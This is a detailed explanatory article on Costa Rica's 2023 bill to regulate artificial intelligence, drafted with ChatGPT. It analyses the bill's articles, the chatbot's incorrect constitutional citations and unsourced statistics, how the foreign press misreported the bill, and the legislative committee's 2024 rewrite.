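# Costa Rica's 2023 artificial intelligence bill drafted with ChatGPT

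## How the bill was drafted, filed and reported abroad

Five members of Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly filed a bill called the *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (Law for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica) on 30 May 2023. The sponsors announced that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the text and that they had not edited its output. The Assembly tracks the bill as file (*expediente*) no. 23.771, and at least three texts have carried that number. The sponsors filed a text with 19 articles in 2023 (the 2023 text). The science ministry commented on a different version in 2024, and a committee attached a third, with 18 articles, to its report of 12 September 2024 (the 2024 text). No published record shows that any of them became law, though much of the foreign press called the bill a law from the start.

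### From filing to a vote

Any deputy may file a bill in Costa Rica. The Assembly gives it a number and prints it in *La Gaceta*, the official gazette. A committee of deputies then studies it, asks public bodies and outside groups for their views, and votes. If most members want the bill to pass, they sign a majority report (*dictamen afirmativo de mayoría*) recommending it to the plenary, the full Assembly of 57 deputies. The plenary debates and votes on the bill twice, on different days, before it goes to the president for signature.

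The bill, file no. 23.771, went to the committee on science, technology and education. According to the committee's majority report, *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2024), *La Gaceta* published the bill on 7 June 2023, and the committee received it on 30 August and put it on its agenda on 7 September. The first wave of foreign articles appeared in the three months after publication, before any committee had begun work on the bill.

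A committee can also pass a motion to replace a bill's entire wording with a substitute text (*texto sustitutivo*) under the same file number. The cover of Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la implementación de sistemas de inteligencia artificial (IA)* (2025) records that the same committee did this to a later AI bill, no. 24.484, on 23 October 2025. A file number alone therefore does not identify which version of a bill is meant, and this has caused trouble with no. 23.771.

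Bills also expire under article 119 of the Assembly's rules, which sends any bill not passed within four years to the archive unless the deputies vote to extend the deadline (the *plazo cuatrienal*). Ferraro Castro (2025), writing for Technical Services, the Assembly's legal and research staff, noted that a proposal to digitise notaries' indexes expired this way on 6 October 2023.

The Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT) and SUTEL, the telecommunications regulator, sent the committee comments on the bill in 2024. The executive has its own AI policy plan, the National AI Strategy 2024–2027, which is separate from any bill. The OECD, of which Costa Rica is a member, lists national AI guidelines that follow the strategy.

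### The sponsors

Vanessa Castro, of the centre-right Social Christian Unity Party (PUSC), led the filing. Deputies from four other parties also signed: José Joaquín Hernández of the National Liberation Party, the largest in the Assembly; Manuel Morales of the Social Democratic Progress Party, which had brought President Rodrigo Chaves to power the year before; Olga Morera of the New Republic Party, a conservative evangelical party; and Rocío Alfaro of the left-wing Broad Front. It was unusual for a left-wing deputy and an evangelical conservative to sign the same bill. Six parties had won seats in 2022, and the five with a deputy on the bill held 51 of the 57 seats. Each deputy signed individually, however, so the signatures did not commit their parties' votes, and one signature would have been enough to file the bill.

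The missing party was the Liberal Progressive Party. However, a copy of the bill from May 2023, Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (2023), posted by the website Cambio Político, has the name of Johana Obando, a Liberal Progressive deputy, typed fifth at the bottom in place of Alfaro's. A typed name does not prove that Obando signed or meant to. The official version and the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's majority report both list Alfaro. By July, Obando was telling a foreign reporter that she opposed the bill, partly because ChatGPT had invented some of its contents.

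### The prompt

The sponsors printed their instruction to ChatGPT on the bill's first page. In the official version, Castro Mora's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica*, the instruction is a single sentence. They told ChatGPT to think as a lawyer and legislative adviser, use technical vocabulary, produce a bill regulating AI that took account of Costa Rica's 1949 Constitution, and ask about anything it was unsure of.

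The sponsors called this a "sequential" prompt, which suggests several steps, but only one instruction was published. They did not record any questions ChatGPT may have asked, the deputies' answers, or any follow-up requests or rejected drafts. They named the tool as "ChatGPT-4", presumably ChatGPT running GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Nobody can reproduce the exchange from this record. Even a full transcript would not regenerate the same bill, because ChatGPT words its answer differently each time it receives the same request.

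The text contains some hints that it combines more than one ChatGPT reply. Article 4 begins by offering "some relevant aspects of the Constitution" that could complement the proposed legislation, which reads more like a chatbot's answer to a follow-up question than a statute. Article 14 lists things that the existing telecommunications law "could" contain. In the copy on Cambio Político, which predates the Assembly's tidying, the headings switch between "ARTÍCULO" in capitals and "Artículo" in lower case. Articles 1 to 4 have capitals, 5 and 6 have lower case, 7 to 10 have capitals again, and the switching continues to the end. These details don't prove that somebody pasted several answers together, but they are what one would expect in that case. If so, a person chose the pieces and their order, even if nobody changed the wording within them.

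### What "drafted by ChatGPT" meant

There are three accounts of how the bill was written. The sponsors made the most modest claim in the bill itself, saying that they had developed it "with the assistance of" ChatGPT-4 and had not altered what the tool generated. Castro went further in speaking to the press. The Spanish news agency EFE, in a story carried by the news site Monitoreamos, quoted her as calling the bill the work of an artificial intelligence "in its entirety", and her party announced it as the first bill in the country's history made with AI. Foreign reporters later settled on a third version, in which the deputies had sent ChatGPT's text to the legislature verbatim.

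Castro's version is too strong, because the sponsors wrote the opening paragraphs themselves. There they present the prompt, explain why the deputies were filing the bill, and argue that a small country can take the risk of being disruptive. They then state that the virtual assistant wrote the explanatory memorandum that follows. The sponsors attributed only the memorandum and the 19 articles to ChatGPT.

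"Verbatim" is nearly accurate for that part, as far as anyone can check without the transcript. The Assembly's staff reviewed the text before uploading it on 31 May 2023, and a note at the end of the official version mentions formal adjustments. The official version differs from the earlier copy on Cambio Político only in commas, accents, capitals and small words. For example, the staff added the missing articles to "el desarrollo, implementación y uso" of AI, making it "el desarrollo, la implementación y el uso". They left the substance unchanged, including its mistakes.

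The paragraphs written by people and those generated by ChatGPT also differ on whether regulation is needed. Castro Mora and the other sponsors wrote that they meant to open a discussion and find out whether AI needed regulating and, if so, how to do it with the human person at the centre. They expected the committee to bring in experts, consult, and enrich the bill with what little foreign experience existed. A page later, the generated memorandum calls regulation imperative and requests prompt approval of the law. Readers who take the memorandum for the deputies' own case will think the deputies were far more certain than they claimed to be.

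Castro told EFE that a committee would next interview experts, make changes and decide whether the bill should reach the plenary. Some weeks later she told another reporter that AI was one more legislative tool, one that "still needs the human hand". Yet the sponsors had filed the text unedited, apparently, judging by the bill, as a demonstration. This worked as publicity, but it left the committee and anyone who read the bill in the meantime to check every article.

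### How the story travelled

The earliest reports were mostly careful. On 2 June 2023 The Tico Times' *Harnessing AI* reported, for English-speaking readers in Costa Rica, that five deputies from several parties had drafted a bill with the assistance of AI, and named them. Marcasur's *Costa Rican Congress Introduces Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence…Using Artificial Intelligence*, a short item for the legal trade, gave two accounts of the authorship. The reporter described the bill as written "with the help of" ChatGPT, while the party described it as "entirely crafted" by ChatGPT.

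The English articles in The Tico Times and Marcasur share a more serious error. Article 9 of the 2023 text promotes research into *explicabilidad* (explainability), a system's capacity to give clear reasons for its decisions. EFE reported the word correctly, but both English articles rendered it as "applicability", which changed a provision about making AI answerable to the people it affects into one about making AI more useful.

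Most readers abroad learned of the bill from a single article, *ChatGPT drafts law as Latin America seeks to regulate AI*, published by mid-July 2023 on Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. The article opened with Costa Rica but was about the whole region, and much of it dealt with Brazil, Mexico and Peru. Costa Rica was the eighth country in the region to discuss or approve an AI law in a year. Castro told the reporter that there had been "many positive reactions" but that many people found the idea very risky, and Obando gave her objections. The reporter noted that amendments and further debate would follow.

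The outlets that rewrote the original article kept the anecdote and dropped most of the rest. A Malaysian reprint, The Star's *A law on AI* (2023), had a headline about a law "created by AI". DailyAI (2023) reported that the output went to the legislature "as-is". Digital Watch's *Costa Rican lawmakers use ChatGPT to draft AI regulation bill*, which credited Context, kept the favourable responses, omitted the people who saw risks, and referred to Obando as "some lawmakers".

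Analytics Insight's *AI Law Drafted by ChatGPT in Costa Rica Splits Experts* introduced more serious errors. Its title refers to a split among experts, but Context had quoted only two deputies on the Costa Rican bill, one for and one against. The article also changed the deputies' motive. Context had reported that they wanted to draw attention to the need for regulation, whereas Analytics Insight wrote that they used ChatGPT so that they could "focus on" that need, as if to save themselves the work of drafting. A further copy, AIPressRoom's *AI Regulation Drafted by ChatGPT in Costa Rica Splits Consultants*, reads as though software had replaced individual words with synonyms. In it, the deputies tell the chatbot to "suppose like a lawyer" and to create an "invoice" (bill) in line with "the Structure" (the constitution).

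No lawyer will be misled by the invoice. The errors that lasted are the plausible ones, and they have reached reference works:

- **That the government wrote it.** In Hogan Lovells' *Costa Rica*, an online entry by the international law firm, it is the "Costa Rican Government" that used ChatGPT and called its use pivotal. Five deputies filed the bill, only one of them from the president's party. "Pivotal" is also the word in Analytics Vidhya's *ChatGPT makes laws to regulate itself* (2023), another of the July rewrites, as the site's own praise with no official behind it. That may be where the entry got it.
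- **That no human took part.** IPANDETEC (2025), a digital-rights organisation based in Panama, objected that the deputies had introduced the bill "without human intervention", and thought this possibly irresponsible. People wrote the prompt and the opening paragraphs and put their names to the result. The complaint that stands is narrower: by the sponsors' own account nobody corrected the articles before filing.
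- **That the 2023 text is still the bill.** OECD's *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica (23771)* (2026) has the authorship right, "with the assistance of" ChatGPT. But the entry, which Costa Rica's own contact point added on 30 April 2026, describes a bill that would set up ARIA, the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority of the 2023 text. The committee had replaced that text at least a year and a half earlier.

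### Chatbot-drafted measures elsewhere

Castro's party claimed a first only for Costa Rica. Two US legislators had already introduced measures written with ChatGPT in January 2023. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT wrote from a short instruction, urging Congress to pay attention to AI. He disclosed the authorship at once. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, filed a bill to regulate systems like ChatGPT and mentioned the chatbot's help in its title. The House never adopted Lieu's resolution, and Finegold's bill did not become law. Both legislators, like the Costa Ricans, used ChatGPT's role in the drafting to make a point about AI.

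Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, without telling his colleagues. The council passed it unanimously in October 2023. Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it took effect in November, and said the council would never have put it to a vote had it known. A narrow measure about water meters was likelier to pass than a framework for a whole technology, so the contrast with the two American proposals proves little about the effect of disclosure. In Costa Rica, the sponsors put ChatGPT's name on the first page, and the committee still voted for the bill after rewriting it.

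## What the 2023 text required and what it got wrong

The 2023 text covers almost any software that makes decisions. Article 2 defines artificial intelligence as the technologies and algorithms that let computer systems perform tasks and make decisions on their own, imitating human perception, learning and reasoning. The bill defines a developer as any person or company responsible for designing, building and maintaining such a system. Neither definition has a minimum size or an exemption for research, and no article specifies whether the law would apply to foreign companies with customers in Costa Rica. Read literally, the bill would have required a student to register a homemade model, and perhaps OpenAI to register ChatGPT.

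### Duties and principles

Whether anyone could have enforced this is a separate question. An enforceable duty specifies who must do what and by when, who checks, and what the penalty is. Company law has many such duties. For example, directors must file accounts with a named registry by a fixed date or pay a fine. A statement of principle, such as that AI should treat people equally, can help a judge interpret other rules, but it gives an official very little basis for fining a company that ignores it.

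None of the 19 articles in the version published by the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica meets the whole test. Articles 5, 8, 15 and 16 come closest, because in places they name the people who must act. Article 5 requires developers to register their systems with "the competent authority" and disclose each system's purpose, functions, algorithms and security measures. It sets no deadline and does not require developers to update the entry when the system changes. Article 8 requires developers to take technical and organisational measures against bias but does not define how much bias is too much. Article 15 contains the clearest rule in the text, a ban on using AI for decisions that discriminate by race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, disability or other characteristics that existing law protects. Article 16 requires developers and users to assess a system's effects on human rights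 before putting it into use.

The bill assigns other duties to no one, or to the wrong party. Article 7 requires an impact assessment, a study of a system's risks to people before its use, where the risk to fundamental rights, fairness or safety is high. It does not specify who carries out the study, who reads it or what happens if the results are bad. Article 9 requires AI systems to explain automated decisions, but software cannot owe a legal duty. Article 15 partly repairs this by obliging developers and users to explain how their algorithms work. Article 10 mostly restates Costa Rica's existing data protection rules. Article 15 also guarantees relocation, retraining and fair compensation to workers affected by automation. This could have been the bill's most expensive promise, but the article does not name anyone to pay for it.

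The enforcement provisions are the least detailed part of the bill. Article 12 provides that ARIA, the new regulator, "will be created" with technical and operational autonomy and state funding, but it specifies no board, budget or starting date. Article 13 provides for proportionate and dissuasive sanctions, including fines and temporary or permanent bans, but it sets no amounts and does not specify which penalty applies to which breach. Those omissions might have been a constitutional problem as well as a practical one. Article 39 of the constitution (*Constitución Política de la República de Costa Rica*, 1949, official edition of the Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones) allows punishment only for offences that an earlier law penalises. The courts would have to decide how strictly that applies to a regulator's fines, but a company facing a fine under article 13 would surely have raised the issue.

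Most of the remaining articles are principles or promises. Article 3 lists fairness, responsibility, transparency, privacy and safety as ethical principles. Article 11 provides for rules in six sectors (health, finance, transport, education, justice and public administration), but it leaves out hiring and names no one to write the rules. Article 17 encourages training, and article 19 provides for periodic review. Article 18 provides for phasing the law in by sector but sets no phases, and the closing line brings the whole law into force on publication. Developers would have had to register from the first day, even though there was no office where they could do so.

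### A bank that scores loan applicants

Article 11 explicitly mentions credit assessment, so the text was meant to cover a bank that uses an AI system to score loan applicants.

Article 5 binds only developers, so a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans has to register it only if the bank built it. If the bank bought the system, the vendor has to register it. Article 7 requires an impact assessment when the risk is high, but the text never defines high risk. Loan decisions could qualify, since a refusal can leave a family without a house and the European Union's AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. A bank's lawyer could argue the opposite with about as much support from the Costa Rican text.

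The argument would be pointless, though, because article 16 requires a human rights assessment from every developer and user, whatever the risk. A bank that avoids article 7 would still have to do much the same study. So would a shop with a chatbot on its website. Strictly speaking, the deputies would also have to do one before using ChatGPT to draft a bill. The text does not define "user" either.

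Article 15 requires informed and explicit consent before an AI system collects, stores or uses the applicant's data, while article 10 asks for informed consent and anonymity "whenever possible". A cautious bank would follow the stricter rule and add a consent box to its form. The bill does not specify whether the bank may turn away an applicant who leaves the box blank or must have an employee assess her by hand. The same rule would work even worse for fraud detection, another use that article 11 lists, because the bank would need explicit consent from the people it suspects.

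If she ticks the box, gets a low score and is refused, Article 15 entitles her to ask for the reasons, challenge the decision and receive a review. It sets no time limits and does not specify whether the bank, the regulator or a court conducts the review. It also gives these rights to "citizens". Article 19 of the constitution grants foreigners the same individual and social rights as Costa Ricans, subject to exceptions in law, so a judge might interpret "citizens" to include them, but a Nicaraguan resident would have had to win that argument first. If the bank ignores the applicant, it risks a fine of unknown size.

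### Who is responsible and who supervises

Article 2 defines "algorithmic responsibility" as the attribution of responsibility to AI agents for the results of their decisions, and it defines an AI agent as a computer system. If a bank's scoring software refused someone a loan, this would make the software responsible. Software has no money and cannot appear in court, so in practice the definitions would give the bank an excuse to deny responsibility.

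The damage is limited because no other article uses the term, and article 3 holds the people and organisations involved in AI responsible for their own actions. The bank's lawyer would cite article 2, and the applicant's lawyer would respond with article 3.

The bill names too many possible supervisors. Article 6 gives the job to a competent authority that audits registered systems, investigates complaints and imposes sanctions. A developer who never registered would fall outside those audits. Article 12 gives the job to ARIA, which also issues technical and ethical guidelines. Article 15 encourages the creation of independent bodies that also investigate complaints and impose sanctions. On a sympathetic reading, the authority in article 6 is ARIA under a generic name, but the role of the independent bodies is harder to explain. Several of these bodies could pursue the same bank over the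 same discriminatory model, and the bill has no rule on which goes first.

### The constitution according to article 4

Article 4 attributes rights to five numbered articles of the constitution. Two of the attributions are right, two are wrong, and one is partly right.

| Constitutional article | What the 2023 text attributes to it | What the constitution has there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human dignity as the supreme value | Costa Rica is a democratic, free, independent, multi-ethnic and multicultural republic |
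| 9 | Everyone's right to an effective remedy in the courts | The form of government, the three branches of the state and the electoral court |
| 24 | Respect for privacy and private life | Privacy, liberty and the secrecy of communications |
| 28 | Freedom of expression, including freedom to seek, receive and spread information | Protection from persecution for one's opinions; the right to speak and publish is in article 29 |
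| 33 | Equality before the law and a ban on discrimination | Equality before the law and a ban on discrimination contrary to human dignity |

The constitution does protect dignity, in article 33, and legal redress, in article 41. ChatGPT correctly cited article 33 for equality but did not cite it for dignity, which appears in the same sentence. Later amendments do not explain the errors, because article 1 was last changed in 2015 and article 9 in 2003, according to the Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones.

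Some of the misplaced phrases resemble passages in other legal texts. The freedom to seek, receive and spread information is close to article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty of 1969, and the effective remedy resembles its article 25. Peru's constitution does put human dignity in article 1, as the supreme end of society and the state. The bill's explanatory memorandum also ends by asking the "Congreso de la República" for prompt approval. That is the formal name of the legislature in Peru, Colombia and Guatemala, while Costa Rica's is the Asamblea Legislativa. ChatGPT may have blended Latin American legal texts, which would fit the way language models generate likely wording from patterns in many documents, but this is only a guess.

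These errors are in an article of the bill, so passing it unamended would have put them into law. Nobody would have lost a right, since a statute cannot amend the constitution. But an applicant who followed the bill's reference to article 9 for her right to a remedy would have found a provision on the separation of powers. Article 9 also forbids each branch of government to delegate its own functions. An opponent could have cited that rule only weakly against deputies who let a chatbot write their bill, because they filed the text under their own names and the Assembly kept the power to vote on it.

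### Two statistics without a source

The memorandum uses two figures to argue for urgency. It cites "recent reports" for the claim that 60% of organisations worldwide consider the lack of clear regulation one of the main challenges to deploying AI ethically and safely. It gives no source for its claim that an estimated 85% of AI projects face obstacles because of algorithmic bias and a lack of explainability.

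No source is known for the 60%. The 85% probably comes from a 2018 press release by the research firm Gartner, which forecast that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Both the number and the mention of bias match. However, the memorandum presents the forecast as an estimate about the present, replaces erroneous outcomes with obstacles, and adds lack of explainability as a second cause. That addition may come from Gartner's next piece of advice in the same release, which was to choose transparent AI systems.

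People often misstate this forecast. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that the popular claim that 85% of AI projects fail comes from misreading the same sentence. ChatGPT therefore probably repeated a distorted figure rather than inventing one, though this too is an inference. Even if quoted accurately, the forecast would have been poor support for a law, because it was a consultancy's prediction about a period that had ended five months before the deputies filed the bill.

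The memorandum's foreign examples are also out of date. It cites the EU's data protection regulation and AI ethics guidelines, and Canada's national strategy, but omits the EU's AI Act. A draft of the act had been public since April 2021, and Context reported that the act was what motivated lawmakers across the region.

### Signs of further prompts

The "could" passages in articles 4 and 14 are one hint that the bill combines several ChatGPT replies. Article 14, headed "Implications for the General Telecommunications Law", neither amends that law nor cites any of its articles, although the law had been in force since 2008. The article sets no legal rule, but it makes sense as a reply to a question such as "What would this mean for the telecommunications law?"

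The vocabulary also changes partway through. Article 1 regulates the "development, implementation and use" of AI. Articles 11 and 15 both open by setting rules for its *ejecución* (execution), a word that does not appear in the first ten articles. Article 15 then returns to discrimination, explanations, personal data and supervision, all covered in earlier articles.

The drafters may have given ChatGPT follow-up prompts, perhaps for a list of sectors and then for a chapter on human rights, but this is inferred from the bill's wording. Such prompts would explain several of the contradictions, including the two consent rules and the overlapping impact assessments, because each answer is passable by itself and nobody reconciled them afterwards.

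### The critics and the sponsors' defence

Johana Obando, the deputy who spoke against the bill to Context, said ChatGPT had made up statistics and articles of the constitution. She was largely right, although Articles 1 and 9 do exist with different contents from those the bill gives them, and the 85% figure was more likely distorted than invented.

Her main objection was that the bill was a "list of good wishes" with little force. That is true of most of the bill, but the ban on discriminatory decisions and the duty to register are more than wishes. She also complained that the bill relied on fundamental rights and international conventions without naming them. She was right that no article names a treaty, but articles 4 and 15 do name rights, including privacy and legal redress.

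The sponsors' plan to have a committee improve the text is a decent defence against the "good wishes" charge. Part of a committee's job is to turn principles into duties, and bills not attributed to a chatbot can start out just as vague. A Mexican bill of March 2023, which Context also covered, called for an ethical framework for AI without describing one. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Legislative trends in the regulation of artificial intelligence in Central America* (2025), prepared with IPANDETEC, found bills across the region that were broad but imprecise and left much of their content to later regulations. One of them, a 44-article Costa Rican bill filed in September 2023, also required risk assessment without defining a high risk. The missing definition in article 7 is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to ChatGPT.

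The defence is much weaker for the false citations. A committee can see that a fine has no amount and fill it in, but a citation with an article number looks finished, and a busy reader has little reason to check it. The sponsors disclosed where the text came from but did not warn that parts of it might be false. Checking five articles against a public document takes minutes. The committee did not catch every error either. The 2024 text, attached to the majority report of the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, still places human dignity in article 1 and assigns algorithmic responsibility to computer systems. The sponsors could have printed ChatGPT's output as an annex and filed a corrected version, which would have kept their demonstration and produced a sounder bill.

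IPANDETEC called the filing possibly irresponsible, and its analysis with the Forum on Information and Democracy concluded that lawmakers should avoid using AI at all to help regulate AI. Because a bill binds nobody and the sponsors hid nothing, the harm was mostly limited to the time of the people who had to read and correct the text. The sponsors still should not have skipped a check they could have done themselves.

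The bill is good evidence against filing a chatbot's output unreviewed, but it doesn't justify the call to avoid AI altogether. It is much weaker evidence against a deputy asking ChatGPT for a first draft and then correcting it. A lawyer could have corrected the citations, deleted article 14 and settled on one supervisor in an afternoon, though the missing penalties and definitions would have taken longer.

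## The committee's rewrite and the bill's fate in the Assembly

The committee on science, technology and education rewrote the bill twice. *La Gaceta* published the 2023 text on 7 June 2023, and the committee took it up on 7 September. On 30 April 2024 the committee sent a 16-article substitute text out for comment, and on 12 September 2024 it recommended a further version, the 18-article 2024 text, to the plenary. The bill went onto the plenary's agenda on 23 October 2024, and no published record shows any later step.

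Most of the published opinions on the bill are about its middle version. They show that by April 2024 the bill had already replaced ARIA with MICITT and dropped the fines. The September version added two articles, one declaring the use of AI to be in the public interest and one on levels of risk. It also gave SUTEL a formal role.

### The majority report

Seven deputies signed the report: Johana Obando, José Pablo Sibaja, Andrea Álvarez, Rocío Alfaro, Vanessa Castro, Pilar Cisneros and Kattia Rivera. Castro and Alfaro had sponsored the original bill. Obando's signature is surprising because she had opposed the original bill in the foreign press, but she was signing a different text. The report doesn't give the deputies' individual reasons. If Obando signed because the rewrite had dealt with her complaints, she was only partly right, because it still contains one false constitutional citation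 and has no penalties of its own.

The committee voted without a report from Technical Services, as the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's majority report acknowledges twice. Technical Services lawyers routinely check bills against the constitution, so they would have been the reviewers most likely to catch the citation.

The committee had asked more than twenty organisations and groups of organisations for their views, including UNESCO and the state banks, and it summarised eight replies. Several were brief. Banco Nacional, a state bank, had no comments, and an association of international lawyers declined to give an official opinion. The committee still concluded that the replies had exposed legal gaps and that its substitute text would close them.

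The report overstates the contents of the text in two places. It argues that the law must punish malicious uses of AI, especially the manipulation of public opinion in elections, but the text creates no offence. It also describes a framework that requires human rights assessments before, during and after a system's use, but article 14 requires one only before use.

### What the committee changed

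| Function | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | ARIA, a new authority | MICITT, which must seek SUTEL's technical opinion within SUTEL's field |
| Register | Developers must register their systems | MICITT keeps a register, but no article expressly obliges anyone to join it |
| Risk | "High risk", undefined | Four tiers, from unacceptable to minimal |
| Penalties | Fines and bans of unstated size | None of its own; existing law on damage applies |
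| Automated decisions | Rights to reasons, challenge and review | A right to know how systems decide and by what criteria; professional judgement takes priority |
| Workers affected by automation | Relocation, retraining and fair compensation | Training that MICITT promotes |

Giving the job to MICITT, an existing ministry, was sensible and settled most of the confusion over who was in charge, although SUTEL and the financial regulator SUGEF now each oversee AI in their own sectors. If MICITT departs from SUTEL's opinion, it must justify doing so on grounds of public order or national interest.

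The register is odder, because Article 6 puts MICITT in charge of registering, supervising and auditing AI systems, but developers no longer have a duty to register them. Article 13 requires a *registro de actividades* for high-risk systems, which in context means a log of what the system does rather than registration. MICITT could perhaps require registration by regulation, but a company could fairly argue that the law itself contains no such duty.

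The four risk tiers in article 13 resemble those of the EU's AI Act. The unacceptable tier includes emotion recognition at work and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. High-risk systems, such as those in medical devices and critical infrastructure, must meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. In the limited tier, providers must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and systems that create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Spam filters and video games face no specific restrictions.

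This is an improvement on leaving "high risk" undefined, but article 13 reads more like a summary of the European law than like law. It lists "examples" of prohibited systems and ends its high-risk list with "among others", so a company whose system isn't listed cannot tell whether it is prohibited or high-risk. It also bans the "real-time" categorisation of individuals, which seems to confuse two separate European rules, one on sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data and one on identifying them remotely in real time. The Costa Rican text also lacks the EU act's exception allowing emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons.

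The 2024 text also provides no penalty for breaking these rules. Article 12, headed "Sanctions", provides only that existing law will govern any damage AI causes. Removing the fines also removes the constitutional difficulty that they had no stated amounts. An employer who used emotion recognition on staff would break article 13, and MICITT could verify the breach, but a worker would then have to sue and show damage unless another law already punished the conduct.

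The bank that scores loan applicants would face lighter requirements under this version. It would have no express duty to register, whether it built or bought the system. Its scoring might not count as high risk either, because article 3 defines that as "serious and irreversible consequences" in critical areas, and a bank can reverse a refusal. The bank would still owe a human rights assessment under article 14 and would have to send the results to MICITT and SUTEL, but not to SUGEF, which article 11 makes responsible for the ethical use of AI in credit assessment. The rejected applicant could ask how the system decided and argue that a loan officer's judgement should have come first. She would lose the express rights to challenge the decision and have it reviewed, so her remedy would be an ordinary claim for damages.

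### What survived from the chatbot's draft

The committee removed four of the 2023 text's five constitutional citations, including both correct ones. The citation it kept, in article 4 of the bill, is one of the two that were plainly wrong. It places human dignity in article 1 of the constitution.

Article 3 also keeps the definition that makes AI agents responsible for their own decisions, while article 5 holds developers, implementers and operators responsible for the consequences. The lawyers for the bank and the applicant could therefore still have the same argument.

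The rewrite made the conflict over impact assessments worse. Article 7 still does not say who must assess high-risk systems, while article 14 (the old article 16) still requires all developers and users to carry out a human rights assessment. The rewrite also added duties to the definitions in article 3. The definition of "impact analysis" calls for a prior study of AI in general to decide whether to "approve or reject" its introduction, but does not say who would approve it. The definition of "provider" includes an obligation to carry out impact assessments. A shop that installs a spam filter would face no specific restrictions under article 13, but it would have to carry out a human rights assessment under article 14 and might need approval under article 3.

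Article 17, on research and training, ends with a sentence that its drafters seem to have forgotten to delete. It says that "this approach" adds key research areas and an explicit mention of the most relevant AI techniques, "integrating greater technical detail". The sentence sets no rule and reads like an editor's explanation of a change to the paragraph above. Chatbots often append such explanations when asked to improve a passage, but a human adviser could also have written it. The majority report does not mention a chatbot, so the sentence's origin is unproven. It stayed in the text despite seven signatories and a staff note certifying that the document had been read and checked.

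Other slips suggest haste. The list of ethical principles in article 5 jumps from (f) to (h), apparently because the committee removed a principle on human oversight that was (g) in April. Principle (k) comes after the sentence that closes the list.

### What the consulted bodies asked for

According to the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's summary, MICITT called its designation as governing body a considerable advance, approved of the link to the National AI Strategy, and expressly asked for the law to identify a source of funding. The article numbers it cited match the April version. The September version still does not include a funding source, so the ministry would have to register, supervise and audit the country's AI systems with its existing budget.

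The economy ministry objected that parts of the bill were general and imprecise. It was apparently reading the April version as well, since it quoted a statement of purpose that SUTEL also quoted from that text. A state agency that promotes innovation and research asked for a clear, precise law without "empty" wording. The committee responded by adding detail, particularly on risk, but kept many of the vague phrases.

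SUTEL was the most influential critic. Its competition staff assessed how the April text might affect competition in an internal report of 28 May, *Informe de opinión desde la perspectiva de la competencia* (2024). They approved of the bill's principles but found that it required assessments of high-risk systems without giving a method for identifying them. They asked for risk categories with duties attached to each, a list of banned practices, notice to people dealing with a chatbot, sanctions, and legal authority for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision. The report replaced one of 15 May, but SUTEL's later letter to the Assembly still cited the earlier version.

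That letter, SUTEL's *Criterio sobre el texto sustitutivo del proyecto de ley expediente N° 23771* (2024), dated 10 July, combined the views of three departments on the April text. The competition staff assessed the article on impact assessments against six criteria and found the requirement necessary, proportionate and indispensable, but not effective, predictable or transparent. They warned that companies might put off investing if they could not tell what an assessment involved. The markets department doubted that MICITT could register and supervise every AI system and suggested specifying which systems to cover. It also asked who had to carry out the impact assessment and why ordinary users should have to provide a human rights assessment.

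The quality department instead supplied replacement wording for five articles. All of it gave SUTEL a role, and the committee copied nearly all of it into what became articles 6, 7, 11, 14 and 18. The procedure for writing the criteria for AI impact assessments now includes a clause on public order and national interest. The clause follows an existing telecommunications law, which requires the minister to give such reasons for rejecting SUTEL's advice on allocating radio frequencies.

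The committee also added the risk tiers and the chatbot notice that SUTEL had wanted, but not the sandboxes, the sanctions or a limit on which systems MICITT must supervise. It did not settle who must do the assessments. Part of the reason is probably that adopting finished wording is easier than answering a question. Article 14 ended up slightly absurd, because the committee added the quality department's sentence about sending the results to SUTEL but kept the duty on users that the markets department had asked it to reconsider.

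The University of Costa Rica's council voted on its response on 22 October 2024, nearly six weeks after the majority report, but it had reviewed the April text. Universidad de Costa Rica's *La Gaceta Universitaria* (2025) records that the council recommended that the Assembly not approve the bill until it had considered and incorporated the university's observations. The committee had already addressed a few of them by adding risk categories and a labelling rule for deepfakes, and by removing an empty heading on academic research.

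Other objections apply just as well to the 2024 text:

- The university's computer scientists pointed out that article 1 regulates the "ethical, safe and sustainable" use of AI. Read literally, that leaves out the unethical and unsafe uses.
- The council argued for regulating applications of AI rather than AI itself, and for keeping MICITT's authority away from AI as a field of science.
- It doubted that MICITT had the skills and money to audit AI systems, or any means of controlling those hosted abroad.
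- It objected to making a law depend on a strategy that the government writes. Article 16 of the 2024 text still ties the law's application to whatever National AI Strategy is in force.

The point about article 1 is a little pedantic, because a court would surely read the purpose clause more generously. The doubts about MICITT are harder to dismiss, especially because the ministry itself had asked where the money would come from.

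The Costa Rica Institute of Technology, another public university, did read the September version. The committee sent it out for consultation on 8 October 2024, after voting on it. Article 88 of the constitution requires the Assembly to hear the public universities before it debates and approves bills that concern them, so consulting them after the committee's vote could still be useful before the plenary took up the bill.

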